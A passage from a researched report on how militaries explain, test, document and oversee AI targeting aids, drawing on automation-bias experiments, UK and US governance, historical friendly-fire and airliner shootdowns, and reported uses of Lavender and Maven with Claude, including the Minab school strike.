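In the drone example, an air force might compromise by showing the analyst the cropped image without a score, asking whether the vehicle is military, and then revealing the score and the explanation. That might be feasible for vehicles, with thirty seconds for each flag. It would not catch anything below the cut-off, and the analyst would still know that the detector had flagged every image on the list. The air force could mix in some images that the detector had rejected, but this would give its analysts more work. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

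### Surveys of civilians and officers

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how readily people follow AI in a security setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, with help described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected responses.

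The study has a far larger and more varied sample than the display experiments, and it measures what people did as well as what they said. But it compares different people at one time, so it doesn't prove that teaching someone a little about AI would make them more credulous. Still, it gives armed forces a reason to test people after a short introductory course instead of assuming that any training is better than none. The participants had no heat map or similar aid, so the study shows who tends to over-rely on AI, but not whether explanations would help them.

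Surveys of officers are more relevant to the military, but they record opinions rather than decisions. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, surveyed officers at American war colleges and described the results in *AI and the future of warfare* (2023). Officers could support adopting AI-enhanced weapons while saying they didn't trust them. They might think an adversary will use such weapons anyway, or expect to obey an order to use them. An officer who reports distrust may still accept a wrong recommendation. A survey can't show whether they would, but an experiment could if the same officers judged both correct and incorrect outputs.

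### From students to analysts

Few published experiments test this with serving personnel. Of the 17 in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, 12 used people without relevant expertise, usually students or local residents. Four used experts: nuclear plant operators, airline pilots and, in two cases, ordinary drivers. None of these groups was military, though about half of the experiments were about military tasks. The smallest study had 10 participants.

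Soldiers might do better than students because they know what a fuel truck looks like and take the work more seriously. They might do worse if they are tired, under pressure from a superior who wants a target, or used to a system that has been right all week. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that their students were still improving when the experiments ended. Experiments of two or two and a half hours can't show how people's checking changes after six months with the same detector.

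The stakes are different too. A student who picks the wrong vehicle loses part of a bonus of about 30 Australian dollars. The analyst might kill a family, or leave in place a launcher that kills soldiers the next day. Fear of killing a family would make people reject more flags, and fear of missing a launcher would make them accept more, so it isn't obvious which way real danger would shift the results.

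Errors are also unusually common in these experiments. The programs gave wrong advice in 20 to 38 per cent of missions in the vehicle studies, partly because researchers need enough errors to measure. If a program were wrong once in a hundred missions, a student who completed 200 would see only two errors. People using a fielded system that reliable would have far less reason to look closely. The Australian group tested a milder version of this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, by telling students in advance how reliable the Recommender would be. The fuller display helped students reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but it didn't prevent them from accepting wrong advice too readily when reliability was high.

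The detector in the second district has the opposite problem. Its analysts would quickly learn that most flags are false alarms, and might start dismissing the correct ones too. The Australian evidence suggests that explanations could help more there than in a program that picks munitions and is nearly always right. People may therefore find the munitions program's rare mistakes the hardest to catch, even with a good explanation on the screen.

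An air force could test whether heat maps help its own analysts judge images. It could add images of known tractors and known launchers to their normal lists, show heat maps for a random half of these images, and compare how many tractors and launchers the analysts approve with and without the maps. The analysts would use the real detector under their usual deadlines, and nobody would act on the planted images.

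## What testing and documentation tell users

Armed forces rely mostly on general knowledge about a system because explanations of individual outputs are hard to verify and often don't help people reject wrong ones. They test the system, record where it works and fails, and train people on the results.

Britain has made this its policy. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually called JSP 936, acknowledges that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision in terms people can understand. In the ministry's view, "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", which makes testing critical. Under the directive, teams "must" demonstrate a model's performance across the conditions in which it will be used, but only "should" design it to explain its outputs. The detector falls under these rules, since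 the ministry's examples include software that identifies objects in surveillance images.

### What a useful document would say

Testing and documentation start with the operational design domain, the conditions that engineers designed the system to work in. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to define this domain, test the system throughout it and at its edges, and show that the system behaves safely outside it.

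Civilian researchers developed two kinds of document that suit this approach. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, records who collected a dataset and where, how people labelled it, and what it leaves out. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a trained model, including its intended uses and its error rates for different groups and conditions. The ministry has its own model card template and requires every model for real-world use to come with information on its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses.

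For the detector, a datasheet would reveal that the training images came from exercises in another country with no civilian canvas-covered trucks. The central part of a model card might look like this:

| Terrain and season | Sensor | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Military vehicles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley farms, wet spring | Colour camera | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Hill villages, wet spring | Colour camera | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
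| Valley farms, dry summer | Colour camera | 60 of 500 (12%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Valley farms, night | Thermal camera | 35 of 500 (7%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Snow, any terrain | Either | Not tested | Not tested |

Below the table, the card would list known failures, such as fodder trucks with canvas covers and tractors with raised front loaders. It would also list signs that the detector is outside its limits: snow on the ground, a very low sun, or twice the usual number of flags for the district. A jump in flags could also mean that enemy vehicles have arrived, so the card should include an instruction for the analyst to check a sample by other means before trusting the scores. For the commander, the card should also give the share of flags likely to be correct where few of the vehicles are military.

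An analyst who had read this card would have good reason to double-check any covered truck in the hills. But that warning is on the card only because someone tested the hill villages separately. The experiments with Australian students also showed that knowing a system's record doesn't guarantee that people will use it well.

A log shows what happened after the tests. If the air force records each image, the detector's version, the score, the analyst's decision and anything it later learns about the vehicle, it can recalculate the table with local data. It might notice that analysts now reject most flags from one valley. The ministry requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate". The American think tank CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months later as conditions change. It adds that this monitoring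 duty has yet to become concrete contract terms.

### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose testers want to claim that the detector flags fewer than 1 per cent of ambulances. They photograph n ambulances and the detector flags none of them. If it really flags a proportion p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

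(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The testers can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, they need about 300 ambulances with no false alarms. A detector that flagged 1 per cent of ambulances on average would produce no false alarms in 300 only about 4.9 per cent of the time. If the detector being tested flags one ambulance, the testers need about 475 in total to support the same claim.

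The trials also have to be independent. A drone that films one ambulance for ten seconds at 30 frames per second produces 300 images, but they are much closer to one trial than to 300.

A clean run in one condition is weak evidence of how the system will perform in another. Three kinds of terrain, two seasons and two sensors make 12 combinations, so supporting the claim for every combination takes about 3,600 clean trials. Testers who spread 300 trials evenly over the 12 combinations could truthfully report 300 trials with no failures, but 25 trials per combination would show only that the failure rate in each is probably below 11 per cent.

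The same problem affects measurements of unequal error. If testers check 100 civilian vehicles in the hills and find 8 false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 15 per cent. That range includes the valley's rate of 5 per cent, so the testers can't show that the hills are worse off. With 80 false alarms among 1,000 vehicles, the range narrows to about 6 to 10 per cent and the difference is clear. An unfair error rate is therefore hardest to prove in small communities, which supply few test cases.

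The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent test office, lists common reservations about the test plans the office approved that year. One was that the plans covered too little of the operating environment, including arctic and tropical conditions.

### Updates, deception and language models

All of this holds only if the system stays the same after testing. Suppose engineers retrain the detector on pictures of civilian fodder trucks. False alarms in the hills fall, but the new version may start to miss military trucks with canvas covers. For this reason, the Ministry of Defence requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update. Engineers can run a new detector on thousands of stored images in a few hours, while a new version of a guided munition may need more live firings. If the air force replaced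 its detector every 30 days and had to take new pictures each time, it would have to run 120 trials a day to complete 3,600 before the next replacement.

Engineers who check every version against the same stored images gradually tune the detector to those images, and its scores improve more than its performance in the field. The ministry wants a separate team to verify models on data that the developers haven't used, but that team also needs fresh images from time to time.

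Measured failure rates are even less reliable against deception, because an enemy doesn't choose conditions at random. Suppose one camouflage pattern in a thousand hides a launcher from the detector. Random testing would probably miss it, and the measured failure rate would be tiny. An enemy who discovers the pattern will paint it on every launcher, and the detector will then miss all of them. Testers can hire people to search for such weaknesses, and the ministry's required security analysis should encourage this. But a failed search shows only that those people didn't find a weakness in the time they had.

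A general-purpose language model hardly has a defined domain of use in which to test it. An air force might check a model on 300 one-page patrol reports in English, and then find a night-shift analyst giving it forty pages of translated phone calls. Rewording a question can change the answer, so each new wording is arguably a new test condition. Failures are also harder to count, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the fodder delivery that mattered. The ministry warns that credible but incorrect outputs from these models may mislead operators. Yet it exempts common office AI tools from JSP 936 where the material they produce carries little risk, and an analyst could easily use the same tool for a routine email and for notes on the farmyard. One remedy is to approve a model for a single task with fixed instructions and test it only for that use, but this gives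 up much of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

### The Lords' criticism and the British record

In December 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems compared British practice with the government's promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". The committee supported the aim but found that "aspiration has not lived up to reality" (UK Parliament, *Aspiration vs reality*, 2023). The government responded to each of the committee's recommendations in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

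The committee wanted operators of autonomous weapons to have enough technical knowledge and confidence to override the weapons. The government agreed, but added that operators are unlikely to need a software engineer's knowledge. It said it was exploring licences for military AI operators, with regular recertification.

The committee also asked the government to show Parliament that it could carry out legal weapon reviews of systems that keep learning, with thresholds for when a new review is due. A review determines whether international law prohibits a weapon in some or all circumstances, so a commander can receive restrictions on its use even if the reasoning stays secret. The government replied that another review "would be appropriate" if an update materially changed a weapon, but it gave no threshold, so someone still has to decide whether retraining on fodder trucks is a material change.

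The committee did not find that transparency and challenge were central to the government's approach. The government accepted that it had more to do and promised to publish the minutes of its AI ethics panel. It also called the UK a leader in transparency about military AI.

Much of the reply depended on JSP 936, which the government expected to publish in early 2024, though the public version is dated November 2024. Under it, each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board sends the ministry's second most senior official a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Projects with the most serious ethical risks go to that official or to ministers, while those with moderate or minor risks stay within the organisation. Projects with significant ethical risk should also have an ethics manager and an independent check. The Ministry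 of Defence describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the first year. Seventeen organisations had appointed senior officers, and the ministry judged its implementation of responsible AI to be at a "formative stage". In their statements, all the officers named a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the main difficulty. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry also thought that its governance matched its level of AI activity, but this is a self-assessment based on the officers' statements, and it includes no error rate for any system.

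The senior officers' job is to make sure their organisation has the right processes. Delivery teams and technical experts carry out those processes, and the officers don't test or certify systems themselves. An officer could therefore sign an accurate statement about the air force's procedures without knowing that the detector flags 8 per cent of civilian vehicles in the hills.

One of the directive's tests of acceptability could also hide that figure. Where AI replaces an existing method, the ministry says it may be appropriate to show that the AI performs at least as well overall. Suppose analysts working alone wrongly flag 5 per cent of civilian vehicles everywhere, while the detector wrongly flags 3 per cent of 700 valley vehicles and 8 per cent of 300 hill vehicles. The detector makes 45 mistakes and the analysts make 50, so the detector passes, although false alarms in the hills rise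 from 15 to 24. A separate clause requires an analysis of unwanted bias, which should reveal this if the reviewers break down the results by village.

### Training operators

The Ministry of Defence calls training critical because it helps users learn a system's limits and "calibrate their trust". It wants training to include unusual cases in which people must switch to other ways of working. But when it published the directive, it had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. The 2025 report describes a general digital skills programme and a set of playing cards for discussing AI ethics, but it does not describe a licence for operators.

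General courses teach analysts what automation bias is. Analysts would learn more about how this detector fails by judging a few hundred old images from the district, including some of fodder trucks, and seeing the right answer after each one. This would give them some of the quick feedback that the dog handlers Nathan Wood describes get and analysts usually lack. The air force would have to repeat the exercise after any major retraining of the detector.

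In the United States, tests of all kinds of weapons find poor training. In the 2025 financial year, DOT&E assessed whether 13 systems were suitable for military use and found only three fully suitable. Shortfalls in the others included unreliable hardware and software, safety problems and inadequate training. The office also lists inadequate training and technical manuals among the problems it commonly finds in testing.

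### The American toolkit and test office

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office released a Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. It is a voluntary set of online questions and tools that helps a project team identify risks, record what it did about them and plan how to monitor the system afterwards. The toolkit was meant to put the 2020 principles into practice, and the present status of both is unclear.

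*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that US defence organise the evidence around explicit claims. A team might claim that the detector wrongly flags no more than 6 per cent of civilian vehicles on valley farms in spring, and attach the test results, the origin of the training data and the security reports. This makes gaps easier to see, because a claim about performance in snow would have no supporting evidence attached.

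Evidence is more convincing when it comes from people who didn't build or buy the system, such as DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. In the 2025 financial year, the office assessed the testing of 26 systems and found it adequate for 16, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4. The shortcomings included too little data and differences between the version tested and the version troops received. Most of these systems were ships, aircraft, missiles and networks, so the figures don't measure how well the Pentagon tests AI. But a difference in versions would be especially serious for a learned model, because retraining can change its errors without changing anything the user sees.

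The office had 94 employees before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a steep staff cut in May 2025, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the American watchdog group POGO, reports that the office lost more than half of its staff and dropped 99 programmes from its oversight list. That number somewhat overstates the lost scrutiny, because DOT&E merged some entries and kept others under one of its two kinds of oversight. The list still had 173 systems in September 2025.

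The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects of the reductions. According to Legis1, a website that covers Congress, it found that a halted support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that the remaining officers took on programmes outside their main expertise. DOT&E says that measuring the performance and risk of AI systems requires expertise in software integration and data analysis, and it plans to study what expertise the wider test workforce lacks after the reductions.

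The argument for lighter testing is that it would deliver weapons sooner. GAO notes that weapons programmes often blame delays on problems discovered in testing, and in 2025 it found that major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Combining a supplier's tests with the military's own, as DOT&E now intends, could save time without losing information, but skipping tests leaves troops to discover the problems. The Pentagon's new waiver board can also consider waiving some testing rules.

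### Evaluations of Maven

The Maven Smart System, software for command and for analysing intelligence, is the most prominent case. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command uses it. According to DefenseScoop, a March 2026 memo set an end-of-September deadline for making it a formal programme. DefenseScoop's coverage also includes a photo of a National Guard officer in a class on using the system.

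Official evaluators have examined Maven, but the public can't read what they found. The public entry for the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* lists a title, a report number and one open recommendation. The inspector general classified the report and the text of the recommendation. None of the 28 system evaluations that DOT&E published in the 2025 financial year was about Maven, and the system doesn't appear under its own name on the office's September 2025 list.

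NATO declared its version of the Maven Smart System fully operational in June 2026. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that it met all the requirements of the alliance's operational command and received full security accreditation. This is good evidence that the software runs on NATO's classified networks and does the jobs the command specified, but users can't learn from it how often Maven misidentifies a tractor as a launcher, or in what weather.

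### What secrecy and suppliers keep from users

A list of a detector's known failures would be as useful to an enemy as the detector's explanations, so an air force has good reason to classify it, but the analyst needs it too. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data, and combining data can raise the classification further. If the model card gets the same classification as the model, an analyst from an allied force may be able to see the detector's boxes but not the guidance on when to doubt them. The Ministry of Defence says that when teams can't show everything, they should find other ways to give people sufficient understanding. A short instruction to double-check covered trucks, for example, would reveal much less than the full test results.

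Secrecy also limits access to the rules and records themselves. The general public cannot access the second part of JSP 936, the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*. DOT&E removed links to 25 years of its annual reports, though POGO has archived them.

The Lords committee pointed out that users may also be unable to inspect a third-party model's training data and methods. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, lists opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing among the risks of using AI from industry in national security. An air force can still test a closed model village by village, but it can't look through the training images and see that every canvas-covered truck was military, which would have revealed the fault before any test.

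Contracts could solve part of this. The Ministry of Defence requires documented origins for all training and test data, including data from third parties, but only recommends considering access to the data and algorithms in contracts and settling who owns them. Organisations within the ministry reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms, and some lacked the experience to be what the ministry calls "intelligent customers". A small organisation buying from a large AI company may have little power to demand more.

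### What the file on one box would contain

Suppose the air force strikes the farmyard, the vehicle turns out to be a tractor, and every document is in order. The file would show that officials had approved this version of the detector, the farm was within its tested conditions, the analyst had completed the training, and lawyers had reviewed the system. It would also show that the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian vehicles on valley farms in a wet spring, so it would be unsurprising that the detector had flagged a tractor somewhere in the valley that week.

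The file wouldn't show why the detector flagged this image. An error rate of 5 per cent could equally come from scattered, unrelated mistakes or from a detector that flags every tractor parked in churned mud. Engineers could fix the second kind of fault, and analysts could learn to spot it. If the air force kept the image and that version of the detector, it could edit out the mud and run the detector again to find out which kind it has.

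## Accident investigations and reports from war

After a mistaken strike, investigators can sometimes compare what a machine displayed with what its crew understood. The best such records concern older air defence systems, which followed rules written by engineers. Accounts of systems that use machine learning in recent wars come mainly from journalists and anonymous officials, so they deserve less confidence.

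### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence published a board of inquiry's findings the following year. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

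The Patriot's software classified objects by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover many models from around the world, and a jet descending towards its base could meet them. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on generic threats and did not teach them to recognise false alarms.

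Other failures contributed. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace, from which they might have learned that a friendly aircraft was returning.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). A false ballistic missile track appeared, perhaps because several Patriot radars were interfering with one another. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready. To prevent this, the crew needed to know what the system would do next, not how its software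 classified missiles. The directive's clause on interfaces covers this kind of knowledge.

Testers had known for years that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system for decades, found that neither the software upgrades nor the operators' training had properly addressed the problem. The crews were therefore supervising the system without a good explanation of how it could fail.

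A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that Patriot crews had faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. During the main fighting, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in view of about 60 Patriot units, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending. If the software mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 5,000, it would produce about eight false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly half would be wrong. The Patriot's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, in which a crew that stopped to question each warning might die. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to make that possible.

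Hawley blamed two decisions the Army and its contractors had made long before the war. They had automated the crew's tasks without working out what people would then be able to do, and they had trained crews in routine drills instead of the judgement needed to overrule the machine. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Telling crews to be more vigilant would not have solved this, because people are bad at watching for rare errors and lose skills they seldom use.

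### Correct data on the USS Vincennes

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and misread a machine that is working properly. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, could compare the crew's testimony with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system.

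| | What the crew believed | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Descending towards the ship | Climbing steadily |
| Speed | Accelerating | About 380 knots, normal for an airliner |
| Identification signal | A military code linked to F-14s | A civilian code |

The captain had less than four minutes from first hearing of a possible threat to deciding to fire. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led some of the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The operator who reported a military code may have picked up a signal from an aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left.

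The display also made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude, so he depended on others to read it from smaller ones and call it out. Later analysts suggested that track numbers were another source of confusion. Two ships had given the airliner different numbers, and the software kept one and then reused the other for a US Navy aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

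Fogarty recommended better displays. However, the Navy was investigating itself, and the first public accounts placed the Vincennes in international waters. In 1992, Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior military officer at the time of the incident, acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters. The recordings are therefore stronger evidence of what the crew saw than the inquiry is of why the ship was there.

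### Which lessons apply to learned models

Investigators could read the Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, and engineers could then narrow them. A drone detector's reliance on canvas covers isn't written in any line of code, so engineers have to suspect it before they can correct it. A learned system is therefore harder to repair, although supervising it looks much the same.

The Patriot crew had a minute and the analyst has a few hours, but the board's point about waiting applies to both. A second drone pass may lower the score for the farmyard box, just as a change of course would probably have changed the Tornado's symbol. Hawley's point about training also applies, although a learned model's failures are harder to list.

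The Vincennes case partly supports the use of learned models. Aegis tracked aircraft but didn't identify their types, and a model trained on flight paths might have labelled Iran Air Flight 655 as a probable airliner. It is doubtful that the crew would have believed the label, since they had already misread the altitude. They trusted their own interpretation over correct data, which differs from automation bias, usually studied in experiments by giving people wrong advice.

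### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The most detailed allegations about a machine-learning targeting system concern Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. They said that at one stage in the first weeks, it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

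According to these officers, the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect before authorising an attack, and mainly checked that the person was male. They reasoned that the armed groups had no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

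That check can remove women from the list, but not men whom the system has wrongly marked. The officers said the errors included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. To tell these men apart from fighters, an operator would need the reasons for the score and time to investigate them.

The 10 per cent figure is also less precise than it seems. An error rate of 10 per cent across the full list would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, but the army didn't attack everyone on the list, and the officers said the army changed the cut-off score from time to time. A lower cut-off would add weaker cases and probably more errors. One officer said the training data had classed civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition,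 they would have counted some of the system's errors as correct.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. Under its procedure, analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's directives.

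Some of this conflict is about what the rules were and some is about what people did. An army can require an independent examination while officers under pressure give it 20 seconds, so both descriptions of the review could be accurate. But the two accounts can't both be right about whether the software predicted who was a militant. On that point, an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit gave a public lecture in 2023 describing a machine-learning tool that had helped to find Hamas commanders in 2021, and stressed that people made the decisions. The lecture shows that the unit had used such a tool, but it doesn't confirm the review times or the error rate. The *Guardian* report isn't independent confirmation either, because it used the same officers' accounts, which Abraham had shared with the newspaper.

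The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, reports as established fact that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about militants informed strikes that killed scores of civilians, and that face recognition errors contributed to wrongful arrests. Without the army's logs, outsiders can't tell how many of those errors a longer review would have caught.

### What operators know in Ukraine

Much of the AI on Ukraine's small attack drones only steers them over the last stretch of flight, when jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. The pilot picks a vehicle on the video screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS wrote in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones reaching their targets from 10 or 20 per cent to about 70 or 80 per cent. That would be a large military gain, but the figures don't measure whether pilots choose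 the right targets.

The pilot needs to know when the software loses its target or jumps to a similar object nearby. A pilot who flies many missions and sees the results on video could learn this quickly, because the feedback is more like a dog handler's than an image analyst's. This is an inference from how the drones work. Published accounts focus on performance and production and contain little systematic evidence about what operators understand or how often they reject the software's suggestions.

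Performance has also varied widely. The Brennan Center describes autonomous drones from American start-ups that were error-prone in Ukraine, hard to repair and unable to withstand fairly basic jamming, so Ukrainian forces made limited use of them.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States used AI in targeting on a large scale when it began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Palantir built Maven, which ran Anthropic's language model Claude.

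Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used the two together to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry add that Project Maven, the military programme behind the software, now reports a capacity of 5,000 targets a day.

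A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and 5,000 is one every 17 seconds. These intervals don't measure how long each target was reviewed, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared some of them years earlier. To estimate the review time, an outsider would need to know how many reviewers there were and how many of the targets were new.

Claude's exact contribution is also unclear. "Generate and prioritise" could cover both proposing a new target and summarising reports about one that analysts have already confirmed, which are very different tasks. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that such systems can produce a verdict faster than anyone can question it, so Western forces can't keep their existing form of oversight at that speed. Summers wants them to redesign oversight rather than abandon it,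 and to agree now on which judgements must stay with people. Summers is arguing about where the technology is heading, and doesn't identify a particular target in Iran that Claude got wrong.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. In April, the local prosecutor put the death toll at 156, down from an earlier official figure of 168.

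The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the two, watchtowers came down, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Air Force Times notes that the school also had its own website.

The US military's target data still described the old arrangement. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) cites people briefed on a preliminary inquiry, who said that the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding labelled the school a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command. The Washington Post (2026) separately attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

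A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) cites reports that an analyst questioned the building's status as early as 2019, and that officials nevertheless kept revalidating it as a target. The Decoder, which summarises American press reports, describes an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. It isn't clear whether Central Command used this procedure here.

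*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on a school in Minab. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats CNN's account, including that the alerts were built into the platform for developing targets. If this account is right, commanders approved the strikes even though the software had given them a reason to doubt the data.

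Accounts differ on whether AI played a part. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on sources who attributed the strike to human error. They said reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the last day or two, but that people working from outdated information had little reason to doubt this one. The second claim is hard to reconcile with CNN's later report of explicit warnings, unless the reviewers never saw them.

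In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) from Crust News, a strongly partisan site. By the same account, Bloomberg also reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

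Semafor's account and Bloomberg's could both be correct, since relying too much on software is a human error. But "overreliance on AI" doesn't specify which system people relied on or what output it gave them. Maven might have ranked a target that was already in the database, or planners might have assumed the software had checked the target's date. The phrase might describe the campaign's target list in general and have little to do with the school. The mistaken label was years older than the war, so it would be wrong to assume Claude produced it just because Central Command was using Claude that day.

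An explanation of the software's output might not have helped either. If a program had recommended the school because the database listed it as part of a naval base, that reason would have been a faithful and quite persuasive explanation. A reviewer needed to know that the entry was years old and to look at a recent picture. A warning about the entry's age would be specific and checkable, like those that worked best in the display experiments, but it can't work if commanders are free to ignore it when they are in a hurry.

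Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026), based on the preliminary findings alone, that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Crust News reports that the mission considered Minab one of them, and that the State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible.

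President Trump first blamed Iran. By July, he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible but doubted that any report could be conclusive. The Associated Press (2026) reported that month that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings.

Investigators may also have less information than Fogarty did. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual in-depth review of the intelligence, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid repeating the mistake. A US official disputed the criticism and told Cohen that an independent investigation was meant to replace the review. The official also said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which fits the reports about the database.

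### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted whether someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and intervene in time, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). She also said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

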